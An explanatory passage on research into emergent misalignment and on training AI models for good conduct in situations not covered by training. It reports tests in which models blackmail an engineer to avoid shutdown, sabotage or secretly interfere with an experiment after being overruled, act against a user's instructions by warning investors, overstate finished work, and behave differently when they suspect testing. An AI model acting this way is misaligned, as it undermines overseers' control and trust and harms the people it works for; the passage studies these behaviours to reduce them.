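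Both could be right, because they measured different things. Evans's team tracked the probability of misaligned answers, which can reveal a small change, while Schreiber and Goldstein tested for a significant difference between samples of 720 answers. A version they count as "safe" may therefore already have changed slightly. Early stopping still seems worth doing for code. It didn't work for reckless medical advice, where no model could keep 90 percent of its performance on the task without showing misalignment on Schreiber and Goldstein's tests. However, many of those tests were about harm and safety, so they were close to the training data.

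### Does size make it worse?

The first experiments suggested that larger models were more likely to give misaligned answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more affected. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. But only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Size also left much of the variation between models unexplained. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 was about twice as badly affected as its base model, which has the same number of parameters.

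Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If a model showed a behavior at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after, its score was

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.5, and a score of 1 means the model always behaves badly. The table shows the average scores.

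| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The highest and lowest scores should be read with some caution. Ministral 3 also got worse at ordinary tests, so part of its score may reflect wrong answers rather than bad intentions. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the LoRA adapters reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect.

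The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for code depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found that larger ones were slightly less misaligned, though the trend could have been due to chance. Below 100 billion parameters, the choice of model therefore matters more than its size. Above 200 billion, the risk of misalignment may well be higher, but that conclusion rests on very few models. None of this is evidence that a model with more capacity will reliably choose the pattern its developer intended.

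### Predicting the next case

Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the surprising results. Someone who had read about personas in 2024 might have guessed that training on bad code would bring out a malicious persona, but could as easily have guessed a careless programmer. To be useful in advance, an explanation has to let researchers predict which of several patterns a new dataset will produce, and how strongly.

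There has been real progress on the strength of the effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate in the training subject, p_out is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. If a were −0.5 and b were 0.5, a model that was unsafe on 50 percent of medical questions would be unsafe on 31 percent of those in the other subject, and a model that was unsafe on 84 percent of medical questions would be unsafe on 50 percent of those in the other subject.

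For each pair of subjects, models of different families and sizes fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe answers mainly by teaching the model fewer of them. Training only the last three layers made the line less steep for unsafe answers, so less of the behavior spread once the model had learned it well, but it made little difference for flattery.

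When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's rates from a line fitted to the others, the line typically explained 94 percent of the variation for flattery and 67 percent for unsafe answers. Some models fit the line poorly. The method also requires knowing which behavior to look for and first measuring it in both subjects on other models, so it could not have predicted that training on a list of birds would produce the 19th-century character.

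Predicting which side effect a dataset will cause is harder. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways, such as making it resist shutdown. For 64 of the datasets, they asked machine-learning researchers to pick out a behavior that the data would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time.

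The searches favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people would probably make better predictions on typical data. But the researchers only had to recognize a side effect that someone else had listed, while a bank checking its 4,000 answers would have to think of the side effect before it could test for it.

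## Training for good conduct in situations the training left out

Suppose the bank gives its model software tools and has it check accounts overnight. The model finds that a manager has been moving customers' money into his own account. None of the 4,000 training answers involves fraud or shows the model working unsupervised. The bank could write an example about this fraud, but it can't write one for every kind of misconduct. Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem on a larger scale, so they depend on good conduct carrying over to situations they didn't train on.

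Much of the public evidence comes from tests of agentic misalignment, in which a model works as a company's agent in an invented scenario and can protect itself or its goals by acting unethically. In the best-known test, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind this change in a longer version, also called *Teaching Claude Why*.

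### From chat to tools

Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models for good conduct almost entirely on chats. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in the blackmail scenario, the model reads emails and acts through tools, and nobody asks it to do anything harmful.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded misconduct. They now think the misconduct came mainly from a gap in the training, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In their account, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would.

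In one experiment, researchers changed the name of the AI in a test scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the name wasn't Claude. In another, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it the same general fine-tuning as a comparison model. The stories weren't written around blackmail or the other test scenarios, but the model misbehaved much less often than the comparison model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites related research in which models returned to tendencies from pretraining after further training.

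The stories provide the better evidence, because the two models differed only in whether they were trained on them. The result shows that the text a model is trained on can affect its conduct in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover. This doesn't mean that science fiction caused the original misconduct, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

Anthropic also narrowed the gap by adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to the chats it used for RL. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct on the agent tests improved somewhat faster.

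### Good behavior with and without reasons

Training a model directly on the missing situations can still leave much of the misconduct in place. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios very similar to tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They kept about 10,000 responses, or 30 million tokens, in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. SFT on these responses reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across the tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

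The researchers then generated the responses with added instructions telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within accepted rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. Misconduct fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

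The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it gave more of its ethical reasons. In one response from the first set, a model that assesses damaged fishing boats mostly discusses its goal of keeping boats safe before declining to sabotage a rival system. In a response from the second set, the model considers its duty not to falsify records and plans to object through proper channels.

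The difference may matter because a refusal without a stated reason is consistent with several motives. A model could learn to refuse because sabotage is wrong, or only because this particular sabotage wouldn't serve its goals. A written reason rules out some of these possibilities.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

Training a model on near-copies of a test makes the test a less reliable guide to how the model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wrote conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with nothing of its own at stake. In one, a security specialist at a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, the same as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

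To write each of these conversations, Claude drafted and revised a user's question. It then answered the question, having been instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Finally, it compared the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it.

To see which steps mattered, the researchers left them out one at a time. When they skipped revising the question, misconduct was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewriting, it was 19 percent, barely better than the original 22. Conversations about ethics therefore do little by themselves, even when the model has instructions to answer them well. The rewriting may have changed both the advice and the reasons for it, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

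On a broader automated audit, the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, while training on test-like scenarios didn't bring a similar improvement. Anthropic also trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like scenarios. It almost never chose blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

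The same model improved much more from 3 million tokens of advice than from 30 million tokens of test-like refusals, so lack of capacity can't explain these results. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at other sizes.

### Explaining the standards first

A developer can also describe its standards to a model before showing it any examples. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Models that answered open questions about the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 answers somewhat differently depending on whether it is asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

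The improvement lasted through further RL, but that RL also trained for harmless behavior. Training for other purposes may reduce the improvement, as when long reasoning weakened refusals in an earlier experiment.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents can determine which pattern a model learns from its examples. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. Their simplest experiment used chats in which the model prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things or from liking American things.

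The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about a different spec. They then gave both copies the same fine-tuning on the cheese chats. The copies still ended up with different values. The first preferred cheaper items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

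### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They pointed out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese chats. To measure what the combination adds, they calculated

I = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

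T is the strength of the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 45 percent after training on the chats alone, and 50 percent after training on the documents alone. If the two effects added up, training on both would give 55 percent. A result of 65 percent, 10 points higher, would make I equal to 0.10.

The measure I ranged from −0.04 to 0.20 across six models and two values. It was clearly above zero in six of the 12 cases and marginally so in one. The documents often had an effect by themselves, but their effect on what a model learned from the cheese chats varied widely between models. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per case and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their results don't refute the first experiment, but they do suggest that its clean split isn't typical.

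### Less misconduct with fewer examples

Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misalignment. The spec they used discusses how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained the models on documents about the spec, then used SFT on single-question conversations that followed it. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, trained on the same kind of conversations with written reasoning included, but without the documents.

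The table shows misconduct in percent, as Li and colleagues reported it and as Baines and colleagues measured it on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

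This is good confirmation of the figures. Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and got similar results, but they reused the released midtraining, so they didn't retest that stage.

The advantage of midtraining narrows as fine-tuning data grows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same misconduct rate. On Qwen3, with enough conversations that included reasoning, training without the documents worked about as well as training with them. Both methods brought the misconduct rate close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

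They also compared three versions of a spec. The first stated five rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third, about as long as the second, split them into many smaller rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. They differed more in how often models twisted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the five rules alone, 12 percent with the smaller rules and 2 percent with the reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

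The bank's rule might be that the account holder must sign a closure form, and the reason might be to prevent anyone else from taking the money. A model can use that reason to work out what to do when the account holder has died. A longer list of rules would help only if someone had thought to include deaths.

### Contrary examples and missing rules

Baines and colleagues found that a few examples can outweigh many documents. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews, either by following a charter that ignores price or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew.

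When following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew in the test, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter. After that, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it still said in chat that it preferred following rules to making a profit. In the reverse experiment, which started with a model trained to favor profit, the share of cases in which the model chose the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent.

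This is a reasonable way for a model to learn, because the other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives equally well and only the contrary ones distinguished between them. It is a problem in practice because real training data contain mistakes. If 2 percent of the bank's answers broke its own policy, that would be just 80 answers.

In the tests of agentic misalignment, the documents gave some protection. When 2 percent of the conversations went against the spec, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6 to 31 percent with midtraining, compared with 65 percent without it. When 20 percent did, even the midtrained model returned to its original rate.

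Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples, which is closer to the problem developers face. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised GLM's success rate from 19 to 53 percent and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains were smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed the two clauses in use.

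In a second setting, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models less likely to use four other rules from the documents. The largest model's use of those four fell from 75 to 50 percent.

Size seems to help somewhat. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, and the largest model gained most on the two missing clauses. But the larger models were also easy to sway with contrary examples. The trading world is simple, and Baines and colleagues used methods they could copy from public sources. They expect that leading developers have better ones.

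### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If a few examples can do this much damage, a developer might try to find and delete them. This often fails, according to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a preliminary report from June 2026. Google DeepMind's earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to the combination of pretraining and SFT, which made filtering the SFT data look promising.

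Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and chose blackmail in a contrived test. To study these traits, the researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from the dataset for Olmo, another developer's model. The fine-tuned model showed both traits when the training answers came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The traits mostly disappeared when the researchers used the dataset's original answers, which came from two models by other developers.

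For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's answer, the original answer, or both mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on the model's confusion about the year, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with the original ones eliminated the confusion. Similarly, deleting 540 prompts that led to role-play had almost no effect on blackmail, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers eliminated it.

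Replacing a bad example trains the model on a different behavior, while deleting it means that other examples or pretraining can still determine what the model does. Google DeepMind doesn't know exactly how the remaining answers passed on the traits. The model may have picked up a general character from them, or they may have contained mild versions of the same behavior that the filter missed. The bank would probably be safer correcting its 80 bad answers than deleting them.

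### Attempts by other developers

Anthropic designed its methods, trained its own models with them and ran most of the tests. Outsiders can't retrain Claude, so the closest check is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash.

SFT on advice conversations improved the model's conduct on all four tests, which included acting as an agent and talking at length with a user who had delusions. Midtraining helped on most of them. The team thought criticizing and rewriting the draft answers was the most important step, though it didn't test this as systematically as Anthropic had.

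Getting this to work took many weeks. The first midtrained models could list the traits they were supposed to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Models could also overgeneralize from good examples. After training on examples of sensibly asking unclear users to clarify, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they were consistent with always asking.

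*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an earlier, less successful attempt at OpenAI. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training.

On questions close to the documents, the models scored in the expected order. On tests of agents, the three models didn't differ overall. On a blackmail test, both groups of documents improved conduct, though the stories of good behavior helped more. The improvement from both groups is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AIs they have read about. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misconduct may make the issue more prominent to the model.

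These documents described fictional AIs and didn't explain the standards the model itself should follow. The researchers also left out safety training, so no examples of good conduct came afterwards. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on stories alone, but not against the combination that Li and colleagues used.

A different OpenAI project got good results without documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an ordinary RL mix. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than one given the same amount of RL without those conversations. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other subjects, the reverse of emergent misalignment. Here too, a developer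 was testing its own model, but the company and method were different.

### Conduct on tests and elsewhere

A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues note that the models in their experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have been in their pretraining data. The models could still have recognized that the situation looked artificial.

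*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic as saying it removed parts of its training that accidentally encouraged talk of being tested. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 wasn't trained on test-like scenarios, but it mentioned being tested about as often, so avoiding such scenarios doesn't solve the problem.

In the LessWrong comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader worried that a model that already knows which AI it is might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before a model learns which AI it is, but conceded that the experiments on misconduct used models that had already learned this. The researcher also conceded that a capable model might later work out that the documents were synthetic.

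The tests also cover few situations. Anthropic accepts this and says its audits can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own in some other scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In one new scenario, a project lead has overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test, but it interfered secretly about as often in those runs as in the others.

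None of the five recent Claude models tested interfered secretly, but they did interfere openly, without permission, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. All five came after Haiku 4.5 and so had perfect scores on the blackmail test. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as everyday rates or as a ranking, because they searched for scenarios in which models would fail and developed this scenario using only some of the models.

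Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. A blackmail test wouldn't detect these everyday failures.

Another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios resembles the bank's. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that he wants to hide from investors. In one run, the model helped him conceal the payment and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it found stronger evidence of the fraud, passed information to the company's lawyer and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. A bank that tested only whether its model helps to hide fraud would miss the second kind of failure, in which the model acts without permission.
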